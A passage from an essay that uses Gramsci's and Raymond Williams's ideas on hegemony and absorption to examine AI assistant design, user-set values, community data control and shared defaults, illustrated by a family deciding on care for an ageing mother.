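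Gramsci called studying a job, "and a very tiring one" (p. 42), and thought the children of intellectuals had an advantage because they had picked up its habits at home. He warned against trying to "render easy that which cannot become easy without being distorted" (p. 43). An assistant can make a tax form easy to understand without distorting anything important, but the same may not be true of working out what one owes an ageing parent.

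Designers can have users do more of the thinking themselves. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about meals with an AI system's help. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the system's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. They relied less on wrong suggestions than people who were given an explanation with the suggestion did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced modes for students in which the assistant gives questions and hints before a solution. An assistant for the daughter could similarly ask what she, her brother and her mother each think matters most before offering a list.

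Participants disliked this constraint, which is a commercial problem because a company that made it the default might lose customers to a more obliging rival. If it were optional, it would mainly attract the people who need it least. Gramsci made the same complaint about Gentile's plan to drop grammar lessons.

Gramsci wrote that history leaves traces in each person, and that critical reflection must begin with an inventory of them. Edward Said noticed in *Orientalism* (1978) that the English translation had dropped the sentence about the inventory. A user can't make this inventory alone in a conversation with the assistant that left some of the traces. She would do better to compare the advice she has received with other people's in a class, a union meeting or a family argument.

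### Whether pluralism absorbs opposition

Most of these remedies could turn out to be passive revolutions, which absorb the critics and leave the same companies in charge. The Welsh critic Raymond Williams developed this idea of absorption in *Marxism and Literature* (1977). He divided a culture into dominant, residual and emergent parts, and argued that the dominant part survives by incorporating whatever it can of the other two. Residual culture was formed in the past but is still active, like the religious belief that people should serve others without reward. Emergent culture consists of new meanings and practices, though it is hard to tell at first whether they challenge the dominant culture or are just its latest phase.

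A commenter on Zuckerman's blog suggested, in response to his lecture, that Te Hiku's work combines the residual and the emergent. The language and the elders' voices are residual because they come from a culture that New Zealand's government spent decades suppressing, while the community's control over its own data is emergent because it is new. If a large company offered a Māori setting in its assistant, the residual part would survive without the community's control over its data.

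Williams also distinguished alternative cultures from oppositional ones. Someone with an alternative way of life wants to be left alone with it, whereas someone in opposition wants to change society. Letting users steer an assistant's values readily turns opposition into a mere alternative. A Catholic who thinks everyone neglects old people can set her assistant to agree with her, and she will then have less occasion to notice, or complain about, what it tells everyone else. The Moderates of the Risorgimento absorbed their opponents' able men, and a settings menu similarly absorbs opponents' opinions while leaving the general default unchanged.

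But absorption can bring gains. The principle on disability rights that came out of the 2023 consultation presumably improved some answers, and a family is better off with advice that fits its values. The Moderates' opponents had also wanted a united Italy, and they got one. Looking at what newcomers can do without permission helps distinguish an opposition that has won something from one that has been absorbed. Te Hiku can withdraw its recordings, and a user of Apertus can keep and retrain the model if its makers change course, but a participant in a company's consultation can only submit another comment.

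### Defaults worth sharing

Every assistant has some common defaults, because it has to put something first. Some critics of hegemony write as if the ideal were to have none, but people who disagree about taxes still need the same answer about where to vote and whether a medicine is safe with alcohol. For Fisher and colleagues, such questions call for a plain answer with no attempt at balance. Even pluralism depends on shared values, because an assistant that presents several views fairly is already committed to tolerance and to taking other people seriously.

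Gramsci defended standard Italian on similar grounds. He objected to who chose the standard and who had the chance to learn it. On that view, a widely shared default is acceptable when people with different outlooks have good reason to accept it, and those who don't can find out about it and have some way to change it.

In the case of the mother who has fallen twice this winter, an assistant should first suggest that a doctor look for the cause, whether the family believes in independence or in filial duty. People of any tradition would want to catch a heart problem or a bad combination of pills. Families differ on whether to consider home help or the brother's spare room next, so the assistant could ask what this family prefers before ranking those options.
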